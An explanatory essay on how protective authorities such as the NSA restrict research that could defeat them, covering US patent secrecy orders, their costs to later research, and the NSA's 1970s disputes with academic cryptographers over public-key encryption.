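# When a protective authority restricts research that could defeat it

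## What is at issue, and five questions for judging a restriction

A protective authority is a body or system whose job is to guard the public against some danger and which has the power to restrict what others do. Examples include intelligence agencies, treaty inspectorates, and companies that keep safeguards on their AI models (the training, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving dangerous help). A hypothetical AI system with the power to halt research would also qualify. Such authorities often rely on tools that research could defeat. When an authority restricts that research, it may be protecting the public, its own position, or both.

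The US National Security Agency (NSA) has been in this situation for half a century. It intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and secures those of the United States. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) recounts that the NSA had research on codes largely to itself for decades after the Second World War. Companies and universities took up the subject in the 1970s, and by 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, was considering limits on what Americans outside the government could publish about it. The historian David Kahn reported in *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979) that Inman would confine the limits to a core of critical information whose spread was likely to harm national security. In December 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on breaking codes because the NSA asked them to (*NSA weights restrictions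 on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

The agency's reasons are understandable. Mitchel Wallerstein listed three for a National Academy of Sciences panel in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). Open publication could give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA would struggle to break, alert them to weaknesses in the ciphers they already had, and reveal knowledge that endangered American codes. The Second World War illustrates the stakes. The Allies read German naval messages and steered convoys around the U-boats, while a German specialist kept assuring Grand Admiral Dönitz that nobody could read the navy's Enigma messages.

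Wallerstein also noted that American businesses were coming to depend on electronic records, and that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with them. Strong commercial ciphers were one defence, so too much secrecy about the science could damage the security it was meant to protect. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, likewise warned that vulnerable civilian systems might increasingly threaten national security in its broader sense.

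### How ciphers work and why people trust them

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The procedure can be public, but its users keep the key secret. The key is a string of bits that determines how the procedure scrambles a message. An attacker without the key can try every possible key, a method called brute force. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

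The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. IBM designed the cipher and had used longer keys in earlier versions. Landau mentions one of 64 bits, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) gives the original length as 128 bits. Trying every possible key takes 256 times as much work for a 64-bit key as for a 56-bit key, and nearly 5 × 10²¹ times as much for a 128-bit key.

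Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break codes. Much of it is a search for flaws in a cipher's procedure that let an attacker recover the key or the message with far less work than brute force. Kahn argued in 1979 that codemakers could always stay ahead of codebreakers, because a modest increase in a cipher's capacity greatly multiplied the number of trials an attacker needed. That holds only while nobody has a good shortcut, since a shortcut may let an attacker defeat a key that looked comfortably long.

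In an ordinary cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message, so two people must share it before they can communicate in secret. Public-key encryption, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, removes that step. Each user has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message to Bob with his public key, and only Bob's private key will decrypt it. A variant of the scheme produces electronic signatures that others cannot forge. Both uses are secure only if it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

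One cipher, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable, but it needs as much random key as all the messages its users will ever send, so it suits little besides espionage and the Washington–Moscow hotline. Nobody has proved that the ciphers banks and browsers use are impractical to break, so the evidence of their strength is mostly a record of failed attacks. Skilled people try to break a cipher and publish what they find, and others build on their attempts. If the cipher survives years of this, users have some reason to rely on it. Shafi Goldwasser (2026) similarly argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, and that an absence of known attacks is not enough. She is a Turing Award winner who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

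The history of DES shows the purpose of the scrutiny. The National Bureau of Standards ran the selection, but only the NSA had the skill to evaluate IBM's design. By Kahn's account, the agency's two halves seem to have disagreed about it. The codebreakers wanted a cipher weak enough to solve when foreigners adopted it, while the codemakers wanted a good one for Americans. The compromise strengthened the substitution tables, known as S-boxes, and shortened the key. Outside scientists suspected that IBM and the NSA had also built in a trap door that only the agency could open.

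They could not settle the matter at the time. In the early 1990s academic researchers published work on differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack, and it emerged that IBM and the NSA had known of such attacks in 1975 and that DES resisted them. On that point the agency had been protecting users, and the public found out because outsiders rediscovered the attack. The suspicion was not foolish, though. Landau notes that during the 2000s the NSA issued another algorithm that was insecure, at least against the agency's own interception staff. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed the weakness.

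### What research can threaten

Some research threatens the public directly. If someone published a fast attack on the cipher that protects bank transfers, any competent thief could use it, and the bank's customers would suffer even if the NSA did not exist. Kahn worried that terrorists might feed false messages into the payment system and throw it into chaos.

Other research threatens the authority's means of protecting the public. A strong new cipher doesn't harm its users, but if foreign governments adopt it, it harms the NSA's interception work, and Americans may lose a warning they would otherwise have had. Most of the concern Wallerstein described is about this kind of loss. The loss is real but hard to estimate, and Kahn thought the agency overestimated it. Japan kept its principal diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. In 1960 two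 NSA defectors named countries whose codes the agency was reading, and several of those countries did not change their codes.

Research can also threaten the authority's position by making the authority less necessary or by allowing others to contradict it. When only the NSA could evaluate a cipher, the Bureau of Standards had nobody else to ask about DES. University cryptographers who could do the same analysis were a rival source of judgement. Their work was a form of oversight research, which lets outsiders inspect, test, correct or switch off a protector. Oversight research differs in purpose from research into attacks, but it uses many of the same techniques. A mathematician who checks DES for a trap door is doing cryptanalysis of DES, so a ban on that cryptanalysis would also ban the check.

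A self-protective restriction is a limit that a protective authority puts on research that could defeat, expose or replace the authority or its tools. The term is neutral, because if the tools do protect people, guarding them protects people too.

### Protection and entrenchment in the same act

Entrenchment means making an authority's position hard to challenge or correct, whether or not this serves the public. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the legal scholars Levinson and Sachs (2015) define political entrenchment more broadly, as making change more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. They distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a statute that declares itself unrepealable, from functional entrenchment, which changes who is able to use the rules without changing the rules themselves. Their example of functional entrenchment is a 2011 Wisconsin law that curtailed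 public-sector unions. The law changed no election rules, but the unions had supplied the governing party's opponents with money and volunteers.

A restriction on research can entrench the authority that sought it, even if nobody intended that. Suppose the NSA persuaded every university to publish nothing on code-breaking for ten years. This would offer some protection, because some foreign ciphers that might otherwise have improved would stay readable. But by the end of the ten years, hardly anyone outside the government could tell a sound cipher from a doctored one, so the agency's advice would go largely unchecked. Motive is therefore a poor test of a restriction, since the effect on outsiders is the same whether or not the people who imposed it were sincere.

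Entrenchment is not always bad. Constitutions entrench rights and structures of government on purpose, and most people approve. Levinson and Sachs doubt that the concept has clear limits once it extends beyond formal rules, because so much of ordinary politics consists of trying to make victories last. Whether an entrenching restriction is justified depends on how its drawbacks compare with what the public gets in return.

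### Judging one's own cause

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be judge in their own cause, seems to offer a quicker way to judge a restriction. Justinian's code of Roman law contains a version. The leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, concerns a protective authority. A chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison anyone who practised medicine without its licence, and it apparently kept a share of the fines. Whatever they did for patients, the college's censors were also policing their competitors, and Chief Justice Coke objected that they were "judges, ministers, and parties" all together.

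Two arguments support the maxim. James Madison argued that interest biases judgement, which makes it less accurate. Thomas Hobbes's argument was about fairness. An arbitrator who gains from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe, even if he could not avoid it, and nobody is obliged to trust him. By Hobbes's argument, a researcher could fairly refuse to accept the NSA's word that a paper is too dangerous to print, even if the NSA was right.

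Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. American public law breaks it constantly. Legislators draw their own districts and set their own pay, judges rule on judicial salaries, and regulatory agencies prosecute violations of rules they wrote and then decide the cases. Often this is unavoidable, because somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it judges the limits of their own power. An impartial body may also fail in practice. Arizona set up an independent commission to draw electoral districts, and in 2011 the governor and state senate removed its chair. Even where an impartial judge is available, using one may take too much money or sacrifice too much expertise, institutional independence or willingness to act. Vermeule concludes that a critic must show not only that a conflict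 of interest exists, but also that it is avoidable and that avoiding it would be better overall.

His argument from expertise fits the NSA of the 1970s well, since nobody else in government could evaluate a cipher. But restricting outside research helps keep that expertise scarce, so an authority that does this is in a weak position to appeal to the scarcity. His argument about bias supports the agency, because the researchers also have interests at stake. A scientist who alone decides whether to publish a spectacular attack is weighing other people's safety against their own career. Letting researchers decide would replace one interested judge with another, so it is more useful to compare the NSA deciding alone with a third party that has less to gain.

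### The five questions

Neither the maxim nor the charge of entrenchment separates good restrictions from bad ones. Five narrower questions do better.

1. *What exactly does the research threaten?* The case for a restriction is easiest to make when publication would hurt the public directly. It is harder when the research endangers only the authority's tools, because the authority must then show that the tools protect people, and hardest when only its position is at risk. "National security" can cover all of these, so the phrase alone is not an answer.

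2. *Who decides, and can anyone independent overrule them?* An independent reviewer is someone whom the authority does not control and who can see the evidence. With secret research the evidence is usually the harder part. A reviewer who may not see why a paper is dangerous can only take the authority's word or reject it.

3. *Would others make the discovery anyway?* If they would, a restriction buys time at most, and meanwhile the people who rely on the flawed system do not know about the flaw. George Davida, a computer scientist who had been in a dispute with the NSA over his own work, asked Kahn, "How are you going to clamp down on complexity theory?" He meant the study of how hard problems are to solve, which mathematicians pursue with no thought of codes. Goldwasser makes a similar point about AI: nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside national borders or a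 handful of laboratories.

4. *Does defensive work go on, and are the flaws repaired?* Goldwasser accepts that a discoverer should hold back the details of an attack while others assess it and fix the vulnerable systems. She objects to slowing discovery itself. The time that a delay buys is worth something only if somebody spends it on repairs, and an intelligence agency has a reason to leave some flaws alone, because foreign targets may use the same cipher as the citizens it protects.

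5. *When does the restriction end?* A limit that lasts until engineers have replaced a broken cipher has a natural finish. A limit that lasts as long as the authority finds it useful may have none. In 1982 the NSA was working on codes meant to serve through 2030, and some of its encoding equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, so knowledge about their design could stay sensitive for longer than a scientist's career.

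## Secrecy orders on private inventions in the United States

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application and holds back the patent while the order lasts. The US Patent and Trademark Office issues these orders at the request of defence agencies, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. In 1980 the Office was still keeping one application from 1933 and two from 1936 secret, all three at the NSA's request, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

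The Act applies even to inventions made without government money. *Invention Secrecy*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, notes that the government can impose an order on a patent application that a private person or company produced and owns entirely. These inventors come under the Act because they apply for patents. A patent gives the inventor exclusive rights for a limited time, and in return the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader, including a foreign military engineer, to make it.

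### From application to order

The Patent Office screens every application it receives. Rene Tegtmeyer, an assistant commissioner, explained the procedure to a House subcommittee in hearings published as *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). Staff sorted applications into chemical, electrical and mechanical groups. Examiners with security clearances then compared each application with lists of sensitive subjects supplied by the defence agencies, and showed any match to the agency concerned. In fiscal 1979 the Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under secrecy orders, 200 already bore classification markings when they arrived and 43 did not.

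Under the Act, an agency with a property interest in an invention, usually because an employee or contractor made it, can obtain a secrecy order by stating that disclosure might be detrimental to national security. If the government has no such interest, the Commissioner of Patents decides whether disclosure might be detrimental, and a defence agency then decides whether it would be. If the agency decides that it would, the Commissioner must issue the order. Tegtmeyer called the Office's role "basically ministerial". His staff could still point out that the information was already in print, which led to the withdrawal of 15 orders in 1979.

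The mildest secrecy orders restrict export but let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. The strictest amount to classification, requiring secure storage and forbidding any disclosure. An order binds the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*), and abandoning the application does not end it. In 1980, the penalties for violating an order were a fine of $10,000, two years in prison, or both, and the Commissioner could also treat the application as abandoned. No one had been prosecuted by then.

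An order lasts one year. The agency can renew it any number of times by making an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires it.

### Appeal, compensation and the courts

An inventor who objects must first petition for the order's removal and can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each time the order had ended before the Secretary ruled. Arguing against an order is hard without knowing the reason for it, and until April 1980 the notice did not even name the agency that had requested the order.

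The Act also gives inventors a right to compensation for damage caused by an order and for any government use of the invention. They can claim from when the Patent Office finds the invention patentable until six years after the patent issues. They must first apply to the agency that wanted the order, and can sue if dissatisfied with the result. The House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the services' patent board and its predecessor had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940. Ten of the claims were denied and three were settled without a lawsuit. Defence agencies held that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only likely buyer and did not use the invention. An inventor who hoped to sell to commercial customers had to prove what they would have paid, even though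 the order barred him from describing the invention to them.

Large companies did better. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for past use of a radar invention, and was to receive licence fees after that. David Pelton Moore, an independent inventor, was negotiating with the United Mine Workers over a rubber-based explosive when he received a secrecy order in 1956. The order lasted just over a year, but he said it ended the union's interest. The military had already tested the material, and he learned only 19 years later that the test had gone well.

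Secrecy orders are a form of prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before it is published. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government must meet a heavy burden to justify one. Yet courts have never properly tested the Act under the First Amendment. Nestor searched the case law up to March 2025 and found two relevant challenges. In one, the plaintiff could not identify any order against him. In the other, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over an order on a device to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force had lifted the order by then, so the court held that they no longer had standing to bring the First Amendment claim. They settled in 2015 for $63,000.

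An inventor whose order is still in force would have standing, but would have to argue the case without revealing the invention. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to exclude evidence or end the suit. Nestor thinks that the Act as a whole may well be constitutional, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a restraint, but that particular orders may not be. Other challenges may exist under seal.

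### How long orders last

FAS obtains the Patent Office's counts through freedom-of-information requests. The figures below come from *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy* (Aftergood 2006), *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2008* (Aftergood 2008), and later notices (FAS 2013, 2016, 2017). The last column is the number of orders in force divided by the number rescinded that year.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | Years to clear the stock at that pace |
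|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | 61 |
| 2008 | 5,023 | 68 | 47 | 107 |
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 259 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 284 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 207 |

The number of secrecy orders in effect reached 5,792 in 2018, according to FAS (2018), and 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. A video on patent practice, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts new orders at about 50 a year, out of some 600,000 applications. That rate seems too low to explain the growth in the total, which averaged about 113 a year between 2018 and 2024. The estimate of 50 may exclude applications that arrive already classified.

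The two centuries or more in the last column reflect how seldom agencies lift secrecy orders, and do not predict how long any one order will last. Many orders end quickly. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) found that orders the government eventually lifted had lasted 4.1 years on average, and most commonly one year. That average excludes orders still in force. The figures suggest that agencies drop some orders early and renew most of the others year after year. *Patents Awarded to Formerly Secret Inventions* (Aftergood, 2015) reported that one laser-tracking invention waited from April 1989 until June 2015 for its patent.

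Most secrecy orders cover work that the government paid for. Those on private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders, numbered 21 in fiscal 2013, 39 in 2017 and 18 in 2025.

### A wartime system in peacetime

Congress first authorised secrecy orders in 1917, for use only while the country was at war. It dropped that condition in 1940, and 8,293 orders were in force by the end of 1944. The Patent Office cancelled most of them together in November 1945, after giving the defence agencies 90 days to name exceptions, and 799 remained at the end of the year. One view in the Office was that atomic bomb developments might soon be the only secret cases. By July 1951 the total had risen to 3,435.

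The 1951 Act made the power permanent, with yearly renewal of orders intended as a check. At the hearings a Navy patent lawyer, M. O. Hayes, asked Congress to remove the renewal requirement. His board had tried yearly reviews during the war and found them impossible, because 3,000 orders meant ten re-examinations every working day by engineers who had other work. The American Patent Law Association's witness called peacetime secrecy "a drastic thing" and wanted the requirement kept. Congress kept it, but added a clause letting orders run without review during a national emergency and for six months afterwards.

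President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it remained in force until 1978, when a 1976 statute ended it. So no secrecy order needed renewal until March 1979. The number of orders in force peaked at 6,149 in 1958 and stayed above 4,000 for the next two decades. When the agencies had to review each order, they renewed about 3,300, and by 1980 the total appeared to be the lowest since the summer of 1951.

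The House committee concluded in 1980 that the system "functions today without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". Congress had never explained why secrecy orders were needed in peacetime. The Secretary of Defense's authority had passed so far down the ranks that his office sent nobody to testify when the subcommittee asked for a representative. The test for a secrecy order was also looser than the test for classifying the government's own documents. An official classifying a document had to find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, whereas an order needed only an agency's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental".

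Orders were also easier to impose than to end, because any one of the armed services could request an order but all three had to agree to lift it. In 1949 the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, which handled the services' requests, was considering a petition to release an invention by William Butement and his colleagues, for which corresponding foreign patents had already appeared. The board warned military intelligence that cases like this looked like abuses and could endanger the new law. By 1951 its members favoured release by eight to one, but the Army's Ordnance Department refused, and the order lasted until January 1959.

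Secrecy orders could remain in place through neglect as well as stubbornness. In 1970 the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of secret scrap would have been difficult. But the secrecy order on the patent application for the tiles stayed in place until 1975.

The committee thought the system burdened inventors outside the defence industry most. A contractor could often go on selling a secret invention to the government. Patents then ran for 17 years from the date of issue, so a secrecy order could lengthen the contractor's monopoly by delaying the start of that term.

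### What the screeners look for

The lists that guide the screening are secret, except for the 1971 edition, which FAS obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. One entry covers any weapons system with components that "would bring about a unique result or results". These are subjects for referral, and only about one referral in twenty ended in a secrecy order in 1979, so the list is better evidence of the range of inventions the agencies reviewed than of what they suppressed.

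The government released the 2009 edition of the list with almost everything blacked out except the main headings, which match those of 1971. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the entries under those headings have grown or shrunk. Britain published a comparable list in 2008 with few redactions, and the two countries have a reciprocal arrangement on secret patents, so Nestor doubts that the American redactions were all necessary. The usual defence of such redactions is that harmless details can reveal something sensitive when combined. But an inventor who doesn't know that a field is sensitive cannot take that into account before spending money on work in it.

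In April 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on whether the orders should also be used to withhold patents whose publication would harm the nation's *economic* security, an idea that had come up in the House of Representatives. Companies and lawyers' associations objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. The Office's notice in the Federal Register (2025) still gives national security as the only ground for an order.

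The clearest drift is therefore in duration, since a wartime measure became permanent and orders with a one-year term came to last for decades. The evidence is too thin to say whether the subject matter of the orders drifted too.

### The cost to later research

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used the Second World War as a natural experiment. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25, and then cancelled nearly all of them at once. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications under these orders in agency records and linked them to data on all US patents granted from 1920 to 1979. He excluded the Manhattan Project because its patents were exempt from the mass cancellation.

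Firms that received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effect was strongest among firms outside the wartime research effort and weaker among large ones. A case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggested that secrecy kept inventions off the market while it lasted.

Gross also counted how often later patents cited the secret ones, a rough sign of how much others built on them. Most orders ended on the same day, so inventions from 1941 had usually been secret for much longer than those from 1945. Secret patents filed in 1945 received nearly 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940–41, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. Patents from different years may differ in other ways,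 and findings from a world war may not apply in peacetime.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the peacetime system using 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Because nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, they looked at the older, public patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched these with patents that had led to an ordinary, published invention. The patents in each pair belonged to the same technical class, dated from the same year, and had received the same number of citations by the time the order was issued. If secrecy made no difference, both groups should have continued to attract new work at the same rate.

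While the order was in force, the patents behind secret inventions attracted 40 per cent fewer follow-on inventions than matched patents, and the gap persisted after the order ended. The study calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. The decline was similar among firms outside the defence industry, which suggests that it did not arise only because defence contractors stopped patenting in those fields. A measure based on the similarity of patent texts gave a consistent result. Matching cannot remove every hidden difference between the two groups. The sample also contains only orders that ended, so the effect of the thousands still in force is unknown.

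Neither study can measure the harm that secrecy averted. Gross comes closest, finding that new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. The orders therefore do seem to have kept information out of public view, but this doesn't show whether they denied an enemy anything useful. A 40 per cent loss of follow-on work might be well worth accepting to keep a weapon out of hostile hands, but far too large if the order only hid a paint.

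### The government's defence

The main argument for the Act is that countries develop the inventions for their next war in peacetime. A patent application can also reveal far more than the product does. A Navy lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's wartime anti-fouling paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". The paint had let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of six.

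Otto Halpern's coating for hiding objects from radar supports the argument well, because its military advantage was specific and there was evidence that a rival lacked it. Government reviewers noted in October 1945 that Germany had attempted something similar and fallen substantially short. They saw no immediate commercial use for the coating and recommended continued secrecy. The secrecy order lasted until 1959, and the government paid $305,000 for its use of the invention.

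The paint is a weaker example. The Navy later developed another anti-fouling paint, effective for up to five years, and advertised it to commercial licensees. None of the Navy's three patents on such compounds was ever under a secrecy order. Circumstances may have changed, but the committee considered the standard so vague that its meaning could change over time and between agencies.

Defenders can also argue that agencies use secrecy orders sparingly. Nestor calculates that new orders on private inventors affect less than 0.003 per cent of applications. Agencies sometimes refuse to seek an order even when the inventor wants one. In 2007 an inventor named Farag, who claimed to have a cheap and fast way to separate the uranium used in bombs, sued because the Departments of Defense and Energy would not have his application kept secret. The small number of orders limits the total damage, but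 it does not show that each order was justified, and it leaves few people with a reason to press for reform.

### The five questions applied

Some secrecy orders presumably cover inventions that could injure the public directly, and many protect a military advantage. In 1978 the NSA also obtained orders on two privately developed encryption devices, one by George Davida and the other by Carl Nicolai and his partners. These devices threatened the agency's interception work. Both orders ended within months. The word "detrimental" covers all of these cases, and outsiders seldom learn which one applies.

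The agency that wants an invention kept secret also decides whether it will be. In 1980 the House committee suggested that Congress consider letting the Commissioner of Patents refuse a request, but under the 2025 notice the Commissioner still "must" issue the order. This conflict of interest looks avoidable. Courts already have sealed filings and judges with security clearances, and Nestor proposes letting inventors bring their free-speech claims after an order ends.

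The history of radar suggests that secrecy may not stop others from making the same discovery. Several countries developed radar independently. The Allies kept their radar work strictly secret, yet Japanese bombers were using strips of metal-coated paper against American radar in May 1943, two months before the British first dropped foil over Hamburg. A secrecy order also can't stop an American inventor from publishing before applying for a patent. Patent law has been more lenient toward inventors who do this since 2013, and Nestor argues that this change has weakened the Act.

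Some defensive work can continue under a secrecy order, because the government may use the invention and the inventor can seek permission to disclose it to named people. But an order can keep a defence from those who need it. The Damnjanovics designed their missile countermeasure for both civil and military aircraft, but could not describe it to potential customers while the order was in force.

By statute, a secrecy order ends after one year unless it is renewed, but the large reductions in the number of orders came in 1945 and 1979, when the agencies had to justify all of them at once. Ordinary renewal can be much less thorough. In 1980, two applications were so sensitive that even examiners with security clearances could not read them. The patent board's chairman testified that the orders on such applications were renewed automatically.

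## The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1975 to 1982

The secrecy orders on George Davida's and Carl Nicolai's encryption devices were part of a longer dispute between the NSA and researchers outside the government. The NSA was protecting its ability to read foreign messages, which a professor could reduce by publishing a strong enough cipher. The dispute began over research grants and led by 1982 to a compromise that let cryptographers choose whether to show the agency their papers before publication.

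### Why public cryptography worried the NSA

In the 1970s most buyers of encryption equipment were governments. Admiral Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), for an article in Stanford University's magazine, that the only other early customers he could remember were drug dealers. In 1979 Inman appointed a panel to assess G Group, the NSA codebreakers whose targets included Third World governments. According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the panel found that the group's codebreaking was at an all-time peak, and noted that public cryptography was already producing technology that only specialists had possessed in earlier decades.

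The most important example was public-key encryption. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, now called RSA. It works as follows:

1. Bob picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*.
2. He picks two more numbers, *e* and *d*, such that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). He publishes *n* and *e* and keeps *d* secret.
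3. Alice writes her message as a number *m* smaller than *n*. She raises it to the power *e*, divides by *n* and sends Bob the remainder.
4. Bob raises what he receives to the power *d* and divides by *n*. The remainder is *m*.

If *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, then *n* is 33, and Bob can use 3 for *e* and 7 for *d*. The message 4 becomes 31, the remainder when 4³, or 64, is divided by 33. Bob recovers the 4 by dividing 31⁷ by 33 and taking the remainder. An eavesdropper who can factor *n* can work out *d*. Factoring 33 is trivial, but in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to factor the product of two 100-digit primes.

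Foreign governments could adopt a public-key system from a published description and would no longer need couriers to deliver keys. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, its inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

The NSA also had a reason to welcome better civilian ciphers. It had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of the US government and defence contractors on a large scale. This helped persuade the agency to work on the DES cipher, despite the risk that foreign targets would adopt it. Even then, it asked IBM for a 48-bit key before settling for 56 bits.

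### Who could pay for the research

In 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for thinking so. In the spring of 1977, two NSA officials visited the NSF to discuss coordination. According to Wallerstein, an NSF officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said the NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless it came with reasons.

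The NSA had already seen the proposal from Rivest that led to RSA. According to the NSA's history, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat" and returned the proposal without comment. The Office of Naval Research had paid for part of the work, so Inman visited its director and got a promise to coordinate future grants with the NSA.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes journals and runs conferences, received a letter from a member named J. A. Meyer. He wrote that the arms-export regulations, which cover technical information as well as weapons, applied to its recent articles on encryption, and that the authors and the IEEE might face prosecution. Meyer didn't name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues containing Hellman's articles. He gave only his home address,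 but reporters at *Science* magazine soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman and his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University that October. Hellman wrote a memo to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, asking for advice. He conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that computers had since created a commercial need for encryption, and that poor commercial ciphers were themselves a threat to national security. He added that he had earlier tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

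Three days before the symposium, Schwartz concluded that publication was lawful. The government's most plausible basis for prosecution was the Arms Export Control Act, and such a prosecution might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman remembered Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend Hellman if he was prosecuted, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

The students, Merkle and Pohlig, were in a worse position than Hellman. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs, and a long court case could harm a new PhD more than a tenured professor. They at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they let Hellman present the papers while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

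A Senate committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. The NSA's history supports this but adds that he had been pressing the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under consideration. The letter was counterproductive because it drew national attention to work that the NSA would have preferred foreign governments to overlook.

### The Davida and Nicolai orders

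In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that Davida had invented there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents. The notice did not include a reason, a duration or any information about appeals. Nicolai and his partners, engineers in Seattle, received a similar order on an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell.

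The agency was divided over whether to classify the scrambler. *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) drew attention to a 1996 article in an NSA journal, and a reader's comment on the post quotes the article's account of the case. The invention used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over many radio frequencies and can make it harder to intercept or jam. Neither the research directorate nor the directorate that protected American communications wanted the invention classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that it was too late for secrecy because so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems already existed. The Operations directorate disagreed and called the invention potentially dangerous. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order.

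Two of the three directorates involved had opposed the order, though the public could only take it as the judgement of the government's experts. An outside reviewer with access to the file could have used Rosenblum's argument, but the inventors did not have it and had to rely on publicity.

Both sets of inventors protested, and the press covered their cases widely. The Patent Office lifted the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the order on Nicolai's scrambler that October. A Defense Department memo in the hearings of the House Committee on Government Operations says the Nicolai order ended "during a major media attack on the secrecy system". Nicolai's group claimed $2.5 million in compensation. The Army refused, arguing that the order had ended before the patent was ready to issue, so the government had never withheld the patent. A second claim, to the NSA, was still pending in 1980.

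The secrecy order on Davida's invention may also have lacked a legal basis. The House Committee on Government Operations held that only an agency with a property interest in an invention could request such an order, and that sending NSF-funded inventions to the defence agencies for review therefore violated the plain meaning of the law. The patent that Schneier's commenter identified as Davida's states that the government had rights in it through an NSF grant. If that identification is right, the decision to request an order belonged to the NSF under the committee's reading.

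### Inman's case for restraint

Inman became director at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter, and he asked senior staff for options. They suggested doing nothing, seeking a new law, or asking companies and universities to cooperate voluntarily. G Group favoured doing nothing, because any public discussion might prompt other countries to buy better equipment.

Inman first tried legislation. The agency's lawyers drafted a bill to create a US Cryptologic Board, which could have restricted the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. President Carter's administration and Congress were both moving towards looser controls, and the bill never became law.

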